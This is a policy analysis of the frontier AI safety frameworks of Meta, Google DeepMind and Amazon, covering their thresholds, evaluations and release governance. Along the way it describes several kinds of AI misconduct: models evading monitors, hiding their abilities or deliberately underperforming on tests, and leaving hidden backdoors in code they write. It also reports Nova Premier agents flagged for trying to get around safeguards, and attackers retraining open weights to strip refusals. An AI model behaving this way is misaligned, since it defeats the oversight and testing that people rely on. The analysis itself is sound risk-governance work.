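One harm that meets the criteria is an AI system finding and exploiting flaws in popular software that a team of experts would need a month or more to find. Testers can try this on real code, the attack could cause deaths or huge losses, criminals can't do it cheaply without AI, and the damage would be immediate.

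Zuckerberg's chief fear is that a few people will end up with all the power. This risk would probably not meet the criteria in Meta's framework, because power tends to concentrate gradually and no laboratory test can simulate it. Meta's rules therefore don't measure the danger that its doctrine puts first. Meta could answer that releasing models is its remedy for concentration. But the framework would then cover only the safety reasons against a release, and the main safety reason for releasing would be left to executives' judgement.

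The harms that pass fall into three domains: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Meta added loss of control in version 2 and also changed the main standard for a dangerous model. Under the 2025 version, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that it would be an essential cause. Under the 2026 version, a model rates high if it could "substantially contribute" to one, which requires only that it be a material factor. Meta made the danger levels easier to reach but softened the consequences of reaching them.

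| Level | What puts a model there in 2026 | Action in 2025 | Action in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Further development could substantially contribute to a catastrophe, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk for that kind of release | Stop | Develop with mitigations |
| High | Release could substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
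| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but couldn't substantially contribute | Release | Deploy |

The levels apply to the model before Meta adds safeguards. Meta can release a model rated high or critical only if safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower.

Microsoft has no levels for loss of control, but Meta has a rough procedure. Testers first check for simple warning signs, such as a model reliably finishing software jobs that take a professional two hours or more, or secretly pursuing a second task while doing the first one well. A model that shows any of these signs goes on to harder tests, including whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta or evade the systems that monitor it. Testers also measure how the model tends to behave. For example, Meta would accept a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of whether a model stays honest under pressure,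 and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. Those limits are loose, and Meta says it may revise them.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) reported that Muse Spark lacked the autonomous ability to pose such risks. It also stated that the same standards apply to open, hosted and closed models. The tests behind those standards, however, assume different attackers.

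### One model, hosted and open

Suppose Meta has trained a model called Alder and is deciding whether to offer it through its own app or to publish the weights. Testers begin with simple hacking challenges, each with one target and few defences, and give Alder ten attempts at each. If it solves fewer than 75% in every category, its cybersecurity risk is moderate or lower and the hacking tests end. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk high for that kind of release and holds the release until harder tests are complete.

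For the app, the testers give Alder the software tools that a user might connect to it. In its best category, Alder solves a challenge on 10% of attempts. If the challenges are all equally hard and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving one within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Alder passes for hosted use.

For the open release, Meta assumes that attackers can retrain the model, so the testers retrain it on hacking tasks. Alder's success rate per attempt rises to 15%, and its chance of succeeding within ten attempts becomes 1 − 0.85^10, or 80%. That is above the gate, so the open release has to wait. The two releases get different decisions because the effect of a five-percentage-point rise per attempt grows over ten attempts.

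OpenAI did something similar before Meta adopted this version. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how researchers retrained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its high-risk level.

Alder now faces harder challenges, such as breaking into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm. If it completes even one within ten attempts, its open release counts as high risk. Filters, identity checks and trained refusals could lower the risk of a hosted Alder but, as with Larch, not of an open one. Meta would probably have to keep the weights private or release a less capable version.

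Meta has a separate refusal test for biology, called BioTIER, a set of questions whose answers could help someone make a biological weapon. As an example of an acceptable result for a model above the moderate level, Meta says the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time under ordinary conditions, and at least 40% of the time against every attack in a typical set.

Suppose Alder also rates high in biology. The hosted version refuses 86 of 100 dangerous questions, and 47 under the most effective attack, so it meets both figures. It still answers 53 under that attack, which is tolerable only if account checks and monitoring catch people who keep trying. An attacker then spends a weekend retraining the open version, after which it refuses five of the 100. If Meta counts retraining as an attack, as its general assumption about open weights implies, the open version fails by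 a wide margin.

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because its weights would be public, and announced that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. The announcement doesn't give the model's risk level. Training a model to refuse more requests offers little protection against attackers who can retrain it, so the release decision should rest mainly on how dangerous the model became when testers retrained it. Much depends on whether outsiders can check those results. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised the full evaluation report later.

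Another defence of the release is that it added little marginal risk. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model by some margin but places it behind the best Chinese ones, so an attacker who wanted the most capable downloadable model would have chosen one of those. But Meta's own rules leave little room for this defence. The net-new test compares a harm with what people could do without general-purpose AI, and the main hacking scenarios use a world without frontier AI as their baseline. If Meta applies these fixed baselines strictly, it can't justify its own release by pointing to a rival's earlier one.

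### The board's role

Under the April framework, Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk decides whether to deploy a model. In the August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should make decisions about superintelligence alone. Meta would therefore give its independent board of directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them. He encouraged other companies to do the same.

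Directors who don't report to the executives in charge of a launch could stop a release those executives wanted. But Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes and can replace directors who displease him. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open two months later, it didn't mention whether the board had approved the criteria or reviewed the release.

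## Google DeepMind: tie safeguards to measured capabilities

Google DeepMind ties a model's protections to what tests show the model can do, so its doctrine depends less on prediction than those of Suleyman and Zuckerberg, who both start from a forecast of what will go wrong. The company took this policy, responsible scaling, from others. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, describes Google DeepMind as the third frontier developer to adopt a safety framework.

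### Where responsible scaling came from

The idea took shape in 2023 at METR, then called ARC Evals, the evaluator that later compared the twelve frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first company to adopt it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause scaling (training models with more and more computing power) if a model's abilities got ahead of the protections for its level. A week later, METR published a general version and urged other developers to write their own.

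METR argued that people who disagree about the likelihood of a catastrophe can still agree on what to do if a dangerous ability appears. A sceptic and a pessimist might put the chance that some model will help a novice make a biological weapon within five years at 2% and 70%. They won't agree on whether to pause AI development now, but both can accept that developers should promise to hold back any model that shows this ability until the protections are ready. If holding it back would cost $1 billion, the sceptic expects the promise to cost $20 million, while the pessimist expects it to cost $700 million and thinks that worth paying. The promise also gives the company a commercial reason to do safety research, because it can't sell the model until the safeguards work.

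The two sides still have to agree on which abilities count as dangerous, how to test for them and how much protection is enough. A sceptic who signed because the promise seemed to demand little will be tempted to renegotiate it once a model shows one of those abilities.

Capability thresholds are the first of the common elements that METR found in the published policies. Anthropic has since added a roadmap of goals with target dates that apply whether or not a dangerous capability appears. For example, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished in October 2026, almost three months early, an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters.

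### The levels in version 3.1

Google's current rules are in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. They apply to models whose general abilities come near or exceed those of Google's other models. This definition is better than the one in the Seoul commitments because the rules would still apply if Google fell behind its competitors.

The main thresholds are the Critical Capability Levels. To set one, Google identifies the most likely ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

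| Level | What puts a model there | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Critical: weapons | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ |
| Critical: cyberattack | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to do the same | 2+ |
| Critical: harmful manipulation (exploratory) | It can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with the same result | 2+ |
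| Critical: faster AI research | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Critical: automated AI research | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |
| Tracked: weapons | It gives the same kind of people help that could lead to significant but not severe harm | No set level |
| Tracked: stealth and situational awareness | Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control | No set level |

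The security levels concern theft of the weights. Google takes them from a scale by RAND, an American research organisation, in which each level is designed to stop more capable thieves than the one before. Google added level 2+, which extends RAND's level 2 with defences against insiders and well-funded criminals, such as background checks, staff who look for insider threats and a response team on duty around the clock. Level 3 can include measures that prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone. Level 4 isolates the weights further and strengthens the security of data centres.

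Google weighs the danger of theft against how much security would hinder its research. Foreign governments might want a model that is very good at hacking, and level 2+ isn't designed to stop them from stealing it. Google accepts this risk because defenders could use AI to protect themselves after a theft, and because it thinks tighter security would hold back innovation too much. It recommends far stronger protection for a model that can automate AI research, since a thief with enough computing power could use that model to build much more dangerous ones.

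### One model from alert to release

In a hypothetical example, Google tests a Gemini model called Rowan on 200 problems from laboratory work with dangerous germs. Its experts think a model that solves about 75% of them could be at the critical level for weapons. They have to set the alert threshold low enough that no model can climb from it to 75% before the next full assessment. If the best scores have been rising by two percentage points a month and Google reassesses every six months, the threshold should be no higher than 63%. If progress speeds up to four points a month, Google should lower the threshold to 51% or reassess every three months. The framework gives no such formula, but it allows for both adjustments.

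Rowan scores 66%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a real model, has been in a similar position. It reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. An alert doesn't block a release by itself. Google has to find out how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, with outside experts if it thinks it needs them.

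The assessors give Rowan software tools and extra computing time to test what a determined user could build with it. They then work through a scenario in which a small group with some training and modest funds tries to make a known pathogen. Suppose the project has five stages, and without generative AI the group has a 30% chance of getting through each. Its chance of finishing is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. If Rowan's help raises the chance to 60% at two stages, the group's chance of finishing rises to 0.97%, four times as high. If ten such groups tried in a decade and each success killed 10,000 people, Rowan would add about 730 expected deaths.

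Whether that reaches the critical level depends on how the assessors read "additional expected harm at severe scale". If "severe" describes the attack, 10,000 deaths surely qualify. If it describes the expected increase, 730 deaths might count only as significant, which would put Rowan at the tracked level. The GovAI review criticizes Google for not explaining how significant and severe harm differ in practice. The difference matters because only the critical level requires a safety case.

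Google takes the cautious reading. It trains Rowan to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters, identity checks for some users and monitoring that closes suspicious accounts. Testers called red teams try to get past these safeguards as attackers would. If the safeguards stop nine in ten groups from getting useful help, the increase in expected deaths falls from about 730 to 73. But anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. If a theft would put an unprotected Rowan within every group's reach, even a 5% chance of theft adds back about 33 expected deaths. Google therefore needs level 2+ security as well as safeguards on use.

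Next, Google writes the safety case. Its main claim might be that offering Rowan in the Gemini app won't raise the risk of a biological attack beyond an acceptable level. The supporting claims, each with its own evidence, would be that the red teams failed to get past the safeguards, monitoring catches people who keep trying, the weights are secure, and new tools won't soon make Rowan much more capable. This format makes the argument easier to criticize. A reviewer who discovers that the red teams had two days and no biologists can see which claim has failed and what depended on it. The weakest part is the word "acceptable". Google publishes no figure for it, so a risk of 73 expected deaths could be judged acceptable or unacceptable.

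Rowan can go to the public only after Google's "appropriate governance function" has accepted the remaining risk. Google doesn't identify this body, and the GovAI review objects that readers can't tell who may block a release or what happens when teams disagree. Google's reviewers may consider how many people will get the model, how often people have attempted such attacks, and whether a rival's model is as capable and less protected. Google keeps risk creep out of its thresholds by using a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI, but considering rivals' models lets some of it back into release decisions.

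After the release, Google may revise the safety case, for instance if someone publishes a way around the filters. Any major revision goes back to the same body. A later version of Rowan needs a new assessment if it has new abilities that could undermine the original safety case.

### Misalignment and use inside Google

The safeguards against misuse cover outside customers, while Google considers background checks and access limits enough for its own staff. But a misaligned model could do harm even while working for an honest employee, so Google has the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is a model's ability to get around basic oversight. Situational awareness is its ability to discover and use facts about its setting, such as whether anyone is logging its actions. In 2025 the company's researchers argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was too weak at both to cause severe harm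 by secretly pursuing its own aims.

A model reaches the level when it has enough of these abilities that Google "cannot rule out" that, without additional safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. The GovAI review calls the definition vague because it doesn't specify which tests would decide whether a model has reached the level. That is a weakness, but the wording rightly puts the burden of proof on Google, because the rules apply as soon as it can no longer show that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

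Once a model reaches the level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including that from what it calls high-risk internal deployments. Its examples are building internal security systems and automating AI research. A model that wrote security code could leave itself a way in, and one that ran experiments could tamper with its successor's training. If Google finds the risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards, such as monitoring the chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts or answers.

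Google may also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have harmful inclinations. That judgement is least reliable for the models it applies to, because a model stealthy enough to reach this level might also be able to hide them.

The framework treats the harm at this level as significant, not severe, so a model that could undermine human control does not need a safety case for that reason alone. Google requires one only when a model can speed up or automate AI research, because it expects misalignment to reach a severe scale at that point.

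For those two research levels, Google can draw on its own experience, because it doesn't expect any outsider to try much harder than its own engineers to speed up AI research. An attacker, by contrast, might put more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google's testers do. If Google's researchers aren't getting much faster, the model probably hasn't reached the first research level. But this level describes an acceleration that has already happened, so by the time Google can measure it, the company has less time than before to put level 3 security in place.

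### Four versions in two years

*Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced version 1.0, which covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Version 2.0, in February 2025, addressed misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims behind good behaviour (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). Version 3.0, in September 2025, added harmful manipulation. It also extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are advanced at AI research (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) described its misalignment levels as exploratory and gave no rule for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 supplied that rule, merged misalignment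 with AI research, introduced the tracked levels and raised the recommended security for the three misuse domains to level 2+. It also replaced "large scale" internal use with "high-risk" internal use, so a small but sensitive project now counts.

Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have released a newer version of the framework with the Gemini 4 models. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that version 3.1 was still the latest Google DeepMind listed in late September 2026. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still assessed the model against both critical and tracked levels. Google has promised to review the framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by April 2027.

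### What the tests can miss

Responsible scaling fails if the tests don't find a model's dangerous abilities. If a model completes a dangerous task on one attempt in 50, testers who make 50 attempts have a 36% chance of never seeing it succeed, while an attacker can keep trying. Attackers may also find better ways to prompt the model, or connect it to tools that didn't exist when Google tested it. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

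Google has reasonable answers to most of this. It sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, gives models tools and extra computing power during tests, checks new versions, and learns from incidents after release. If a test underestimates Rowan by eight points, an alert threshold set twelve points below the critical level still gives warning in time.

That margin offers no protection against a model that hides its abilities, because such a model could deliberately score far below its real level. Google does look for this, and the Argon report has a section on evaluation awareness (whether a model notices that it is in a test) and deliberate underperformance. Testers may also get some warning, because a model will probably be clumsy at deceiving them before it is good at it, and Google designed the stealth and situational awareness level to catch a model early. But this works only if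 abilities grow gradually and Google tests often. If a single training run took a model from clumsy to expert, the test results might look normal.

Outside testers can catch mistakes that Google's own testers all make. The Argon report covers independent external testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but the framework commits Google to outside involvement only where Google thinks it appropriate. The GovAI review recommends firmer commitments, such as Anthropic's promise to seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

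### Moving the thresholds

A company that writes its own thresholds can also rewrite them, and it has the most reason to do so when a model is about to cross one. Two changes in Google's wording raise this concern. Under version 3.0, Google might add tests if a model set off an alert while still far from the critical level, whereas under version 3.1 the response "may include updating the alert threshold". Flynn and colleagues wrote that version 3.0 "sharpened" the definitions of the critical levels to pick out the threats that deserve the strictest treatment, which could mean fewer models reach those levels.

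Resetting an alert can be sensible, because people learn to ignore one that keeps going off for harmless models. But the company that wants to launch the model also decides whether the alert was false. The framework doesn't state the alert thresholds, so comparing its versions wouldn't reveal a change to them.

In Google's defence, the science is young, and freezing the 2024 rules would have left out manipulation and misalignment. Most of the visible changes in version 3.1 also made the rules stricter. Google DeepMind lists all four versions with their dates, so readers can check how the published levels have changed. Anthropic similarly archives the original wording of roadmap goals it has completed or "meaningfully modified".

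Google could go further by finalizing each model's thresholds, including the alert thresholds, before it starts testing. Any change would then apply only to later models. The company could still correct a bad threshold, but it couldn't raise one in order to release a model that had just crossed it.

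## Amazon: treat severe risk as a product-security problem

Amazon's safety rules work much like Google's, but Amazon offers no theory of why advanced AI might be dangerous. Its executives talk mostly about AI agents that make mistakes or exceed their permissions, and they propose remedies from cloud security.

### What Amazon says in public

Amazon was already taking this approach in 2023, when it described its safety practices for the first international AI safety summit, in Britain. According to the summary in AGORA's *AI Safety Summit*, the submission mainly covered Amazon's security measures, its channels for reporting vulnerabilities and the AI services of its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

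Amazon commented publicly on whether AI companies should slow down only after other companies had taken sides. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to do so. The heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported him, while the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia said companies should assess and control the risks themselves, as 李 reported in *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (2026), a Chinese news story. Amazon first commented on 17 September, when an unnamed spokesperson said, "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety", according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). Amazon wanted companies to test models fully before release, but it did not call for a slowdown.

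Matt Garman, who runs AWS, published a fuller statement in a blog post on 23 November. He warned that "hype" about AI safety can distract leaders from building better software, according to Bensinger (2026), in *Amazon's AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches*. Google DeepMind's researchers start from a much larger danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), discusses how to prevent harms that could "significantly harm humanity", with misalignment as one of its two main subjects.

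Amazon's leaders believe that some models are dangerous. In June 2026 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the security risks of Anthropic's most advanced models with senior Trump administration officials before the government restricted them, according to the Nashville Herald's *Amazon voiced security worries over Anthropic AI models*. Amazon sells Anthropic's models through its cloud and owns part of the company.

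Amazon gives more detail in formal reports. In October 2025 it answered a long questionnaire for the G7 governments, published as its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). In many of its answers on risk, Amazon refers readers to its safety framework, and for protecting model weights it refers them to the framework's security appendix.

### The case for saying less

The best argument for Amazon's approach is that a company should promise only what it can test. Amazon can run a trial to see whether a model helps people plan an attack, but nobody has a good test for whether a future system would resist human control. Microsoft's framework lists loss of control as a risk but gives testers no levels to apply, so Amazon could argue that leaving it out does not reduce protection.

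Amazon also has long experience with a related problem, because a cloud company has to assume that some employee, customer or program will misbehave. In its framework, Amazon describes giving engineers access only to the services they build or run, making staff log in with hardware security devices, and requiring two people for some sensitive operations. These controls work even if Amazon has misjudged an employee.

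Garman applies the same reasoning to AI. He wrote that trust comes from "engineering systems so that outcomes are controlled regardless of what's running inside them". He thinks an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer. He compared a kill switch to a car's emergency brake, which drivers need but don't rely on. His principle is close to what Suleyman calls containment, but Garman presents it as ordinary good engineering, without Suleyman's warnings about a rival species.

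In December, Garman gave customers a practical reason for such limits. He said that an agent that makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps will finish a 1,000-step job without a mistake only about 35% of the time (Mzekandaba, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*, 2026). (0.999^1000 is about 37%.) AWS's answer is a product called Greenlight, which imposes fixed rules on agents and uses automated reasoning, a method of mathematical proof, to check them.

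A proof covers only the rule as written. A shop might let its agent refund up to $100 at a time. Greenlight could reliably block a refund of $500, but ten refunds of $50 would go through unless the shop had also limited the total. This may be good enough for ordinary errors, because an agent making random mistakes won't often find the gap. A capable agent pursuing the wrong goal might look for it, which was Russell's objection to LeCun's plan to make AI safe by adding rules.

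Amazon also has a commercial reason to emphasise this kind of safety. AWS is betting that stronger safeguards and lower prices will attract businesses as Microsoft and Google catch up, according to AFP's *Amazon Banks on Trust to Drive Business Adoption of AI Agents* (2026). Customers will pay to stop an agent from sending their money to the wrong account, but they have less reason to pay to protect strangers from a biological weapon, so that protection depends more on Amazon's own rules.

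### Three thresholds and two rounds of tests

Those rules are in the *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which Amazon published in February 2025. It has three capability thresholds:

- **Weapons:** the model can coach a non-expert well enough that the person could reliably make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Cyberattack:** the model can help a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking, to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them.
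- **Automated AI research:** the model can do the whole job of human researchers, through to deployment, in building frontier models that pose severe risks.

For weapons and cyberattacks, Amazon measures uplift against publicly available research and tools, such as internet search. If testers count other companies' AI models among those tools, the thresholds could allow risk creep.

Amazon's research threshold is very high because it requires full automation. If a model did 90% of the work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research could go up to ten times as fast without crossing the threshold. Google's first research level is meant to cover that kind of acceleration. Amazon publishes no alert thresholds, though it promises to test models during training as well as before deployment.

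The first round of tests, the maximal capability evaluation, measures the most a model can do. Testers use automated benchmarks, expert attackers and uplift studies like the trial with Larch's novices. The second round, the safeguards evaluation, checks whether Amazon's protections are good enough.

If a model crosses a threshold, the testers report to the chief security officer, the company's lawyers and the senior vice president in charge of the team that built it. Senior leaders then approve the safeguards and review the second round of results before deciding whether to launch. The chief security officer has less of a stake in the launch than the senior vice president, but Amazon doesn't give a veto to either of them or to anyone outside the company.

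### Nova Premier, July 2025

The first model for which Amazon published a full evaluation was Nova Premier, its most capable at the time. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) concluded that the model was safe for public release.

The biology results were less reassuring than that conclusion. Nemesys Insights, a specialist firm, put 120 questions to the model, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering germs. Three experts scored each answer without seeing each other's scores. The model refused 17% of the questions, partly avoided 18% and answered the other 78 directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as ones it definitely should not answer. Krishna and colleagues report this as a false-negative rate of 61%, which implies that the experts marked 72 questions this way in all. The direct answers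 averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the weapons threshold. That is a reasonable reading of the threshold, since good answers don't necessarily enable a novice to build a weapon. But Amazon defines the threshold by uplift, which the study didn't measure because it had no novices and no comparison group with only the internet.

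The cyberattack tests had a different flaw. Nova Premier did better than its predecessor, Nova Pro, on tests of security knowledge, but no better on 40 practical hacking challenges. In one challenge, it planned an attack correctly, but a content filter blocked it before it could write the final code. As with Larch, a test of a model's maximum ability should run without such protections.

METR, which reviewed the evidence on automated research, raised the same problem. In the six research tasks it examined, all of the model's solutions either failed to work or performed much worse than the reference solution, and METR judged the model to be below the threshold. It also looked for early signs of sabotage or strategic deception in simulated research projects and found none. But the filters were on during those simulations, so METR advised Amazon to repeat some tests without them to rule out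 deliberate underperformance.

In the simulations, one AI system invented difficult scenarios for groups of agents, and other models judged whether the agents used tools unsafely or tried to get around safeguards. Over 100 rounds, the judges flagged 32.2% of Nova Premier's agents, compared with 17.4% of Nova Pro's. They raised at least one flag in 56% of Nova Premier's scenarios and 33% of Nova Pro's. Amazon attributed the increase to the newer model's more complex behaviour and found on review that nothing had crossed a critical threshold. But none of the three thresholds concerns agents that get around safeguards, so this behaviour could nearly double without the model crossing one.

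### Nova 2.0 Lite, January 2026

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), the next evaluation, included a much better weapons study. In this uplift study of nearly 800 participants, Nemesys found that the model gave meaningful help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring for those topics. Nemesys placed the model below the threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and below the "overall" threshold.

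This is good evidence that the testing affects what Amazon does, because the company added protections that its framework didn't strictly require. But the paper doesn't give the size of the uplift or explain how Nemesys combined the four kinds of weapon. Under Amazon's wording, help with any one of them would be enough to cross the threshold.

The paper's benchmark scores show how the models changed:

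| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge relevant to biological weapons | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Correcting errors in laboratory procedures | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Solving practical problems in virology | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Hacking challenges, without guidance | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Hacking challenges, with guidance | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

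Both newer models beat expert virologists with internet access, who average 22.1% on the virology test. Their scores don't put either model over the threshold, because a novice also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. But they make the uplift study more important than the benchmarks, which can't measure what a novice would do with the answers.

Nova 2.0 Lite solved four of the 40 hacking challenges without guidance, while the earlier models had each solved one. Amazon's security staff also tested it in realistic practice networks, first on its own and then with human help. They found only a marginal improvement, in cloud security, and concluded that the model wouldn't enable a moderately skilled attacker to find and exploit valuable new flaws.

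METR again judged the model to be below the research threshold, this time mainly from transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. Amazon also gave METR information about how long the company might use a model internally before releasing it. This was useful because Amazon's own rules apply only to public deployment.

### No sign of a revision

Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, which made the first review due by February 2026. The January evaluation still used the original thresholds, a copy from April 2026 has the original text, and Amazon does not appear to have published a newer version since. Microsoft, Google and Meta revised their own frameworks between February and April.

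Amazon may still have kept its promise, because it committed to update the framework only "as necessary" and could have reviewed it without changing anything. California law also calls for yearly framework reviews, but only by large developers that have trained models with very large amounts of computing power. Either way, Amazon could easily have stated that it had reviewed the framework and explained why it had kept the thresholds.

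The framework has since become less suited to Amazon's models. Krishna and colleagues promised safety reports on later Nova models as they became generally available, but none appears to have come out. Constantin reported that Amazon has been retiring most of the line, including Nova Premier. Its open-weight successor, Ergo, appears to have launched without a comparable evaluation. Amazon's commitment to publish safety information when it launches a frontier model should apply to Ergo too.

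Ergo also needs different safeguards. Amazon describes its content filters as "a first and last line of defense", but people who download Ergo can run it without them. The framework mentions training models to resist malicious retraining, which would still help after an open release. But Amazon would have to show that this training holds up against skilled attackers with unlimited time with the weights.

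### What the framework leaves out

Amazon has no threshold for loss of control or harmful manipulation. Among its thresholds, only the one for automated research relates to misalignment. Krishna and colleagues acknowledged in the Nova Premier paper that misaligned research systems could enable "covert sabotage", but the threshold concerns whether a model can build other dangerous models. A model that hid its actions from its supervisors but could not automate research would not cross it.

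A loss-of-control threshold would probably have made no difference to the Nova models, which couldn't reliably complete research tasks. Amazon could not make that argument as convincingly for Ergo, which by the company's own figures beat GPT-6 Astra on a coding benchmark.

Even if Amazon shouldn't set thresholds it can't test, it can name a danger without claiming to measure it. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* lists possible catastrophic outcomes that need more research before Meta can measure them rigorously. Amazon could do the same, and it already has a starting point in the simulations that flagged Nova Premier's agents. It could repeat them for each new model with the filters off and decide beforehand what result would delay a launch.

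Garman would probably answer that good controls make a model's intentions matter less. This approach works best where Amazon or a careful customer runs the model and sets its permissions. The framework applies strict access rules to Amazon's employees, but it has no equivalent rules for a model that Amazon uses to write its own security software. With Ergo, whoever downloads the model decides what it may do.

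## Whether the danger comes from people or from the AI itself

Amazon defines its thresholds as abilities that could do significant harm to the public "if misused". That definition leaves out harm a model does without anyone misusing it. The other three companies have added this danger to their rules, at different times and in varying detail.

### What each company counts as a severe risk

| Severe harm | Source of the danger | Microsoft | Meta | Google | Amazon |
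|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Misuse | Yes | Under study | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Misuse | Yes | Yes, including mass fraud | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | Mostly misuse | Since February 2026, no levels | No | Yes, exploratory | No |
| Automated AI research | Either | Yes | Yes, as a route to loss of control | Yes | Yes |
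| Loss of control | The model itself | Since February 2026, no levels | Since April 2026 | Since February 2025 | No |
| Damage by machines that a model operates | Either | No | Under study | No | No |

Google was the first of the four to cover loss of control, by adding deceptive alignment in February 2025. It defined this as "the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control over AI systems", according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025). Microsoft followed a year later and Meta on 7 April 2026. Microsoft's change log lists the addition in an update that followed the European Union's code of practice and new laws in California and New York, so regulation may have prompted it as much as Suleyman's warnings did.

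The companies' rules don't closely match their doctrines. Microsoft's Suleyman fears the AI itself and Meta's Zuckerberg fears a concentration of power, yet Meta has more detailed tests for loss of control than Microsoft. Microsoft still introduces its framework as a way to track capabilities "that could be misused".

A model that can automate AI research could be dangerous in either way, because a thief could use it to build more dangerous models and a misaligned one could shape its successors. Amazon's threshold mainly concerns misuse, while Google's rules cover both dangers. Meta is still studying nuclear weapons because it thinks attackers lack materials more than knowledge.

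In 2025 the industry was more certain about the risks of misuse than about those of autonomous AI behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) described an emerging consensus on weapons and cyberattacks, but called threats from autonomous behaviour novel and the methods for assessing them still evolving.

### Why the answer changes the safeguards

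Misuse starts with a person who wants to use the model to cause harm. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns and limit who gets access. Most of these safeguards can wait until outsiders are about to use the model, and Google requires its safeguards against misuse only for external deployment.

Those safeguards do little against a misaligned model. Suppose Larch's developer uses it for three months before the release to rewrite the company's login software. An employee makes an ordinary request, so Larch has nothing to refuse, and the employee has permission, so an access check finds nothing wrong. If Larch leaves itself a hidden way into the system, the developer will find it only by checking Larch's work. The developer could have a second engineer review each change, keep logs that Larch can't edit and limit which systems Larch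 can reach. These checks need to be in place from the first day of internal use.

A developer that catches one hacker learns little about its other users. But copies of a model share the same training, so a developer that catches one copy tampering with code should suspect all of them.

Meta accepts this reasoning. It writes that loss of control may be about as likely in internal use as in any other kind of deployment, and promises to regularly assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use. Google checks internal uses that it considers high-risk. Amazon sets conditions only for public release.

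### The case for putting misuse first

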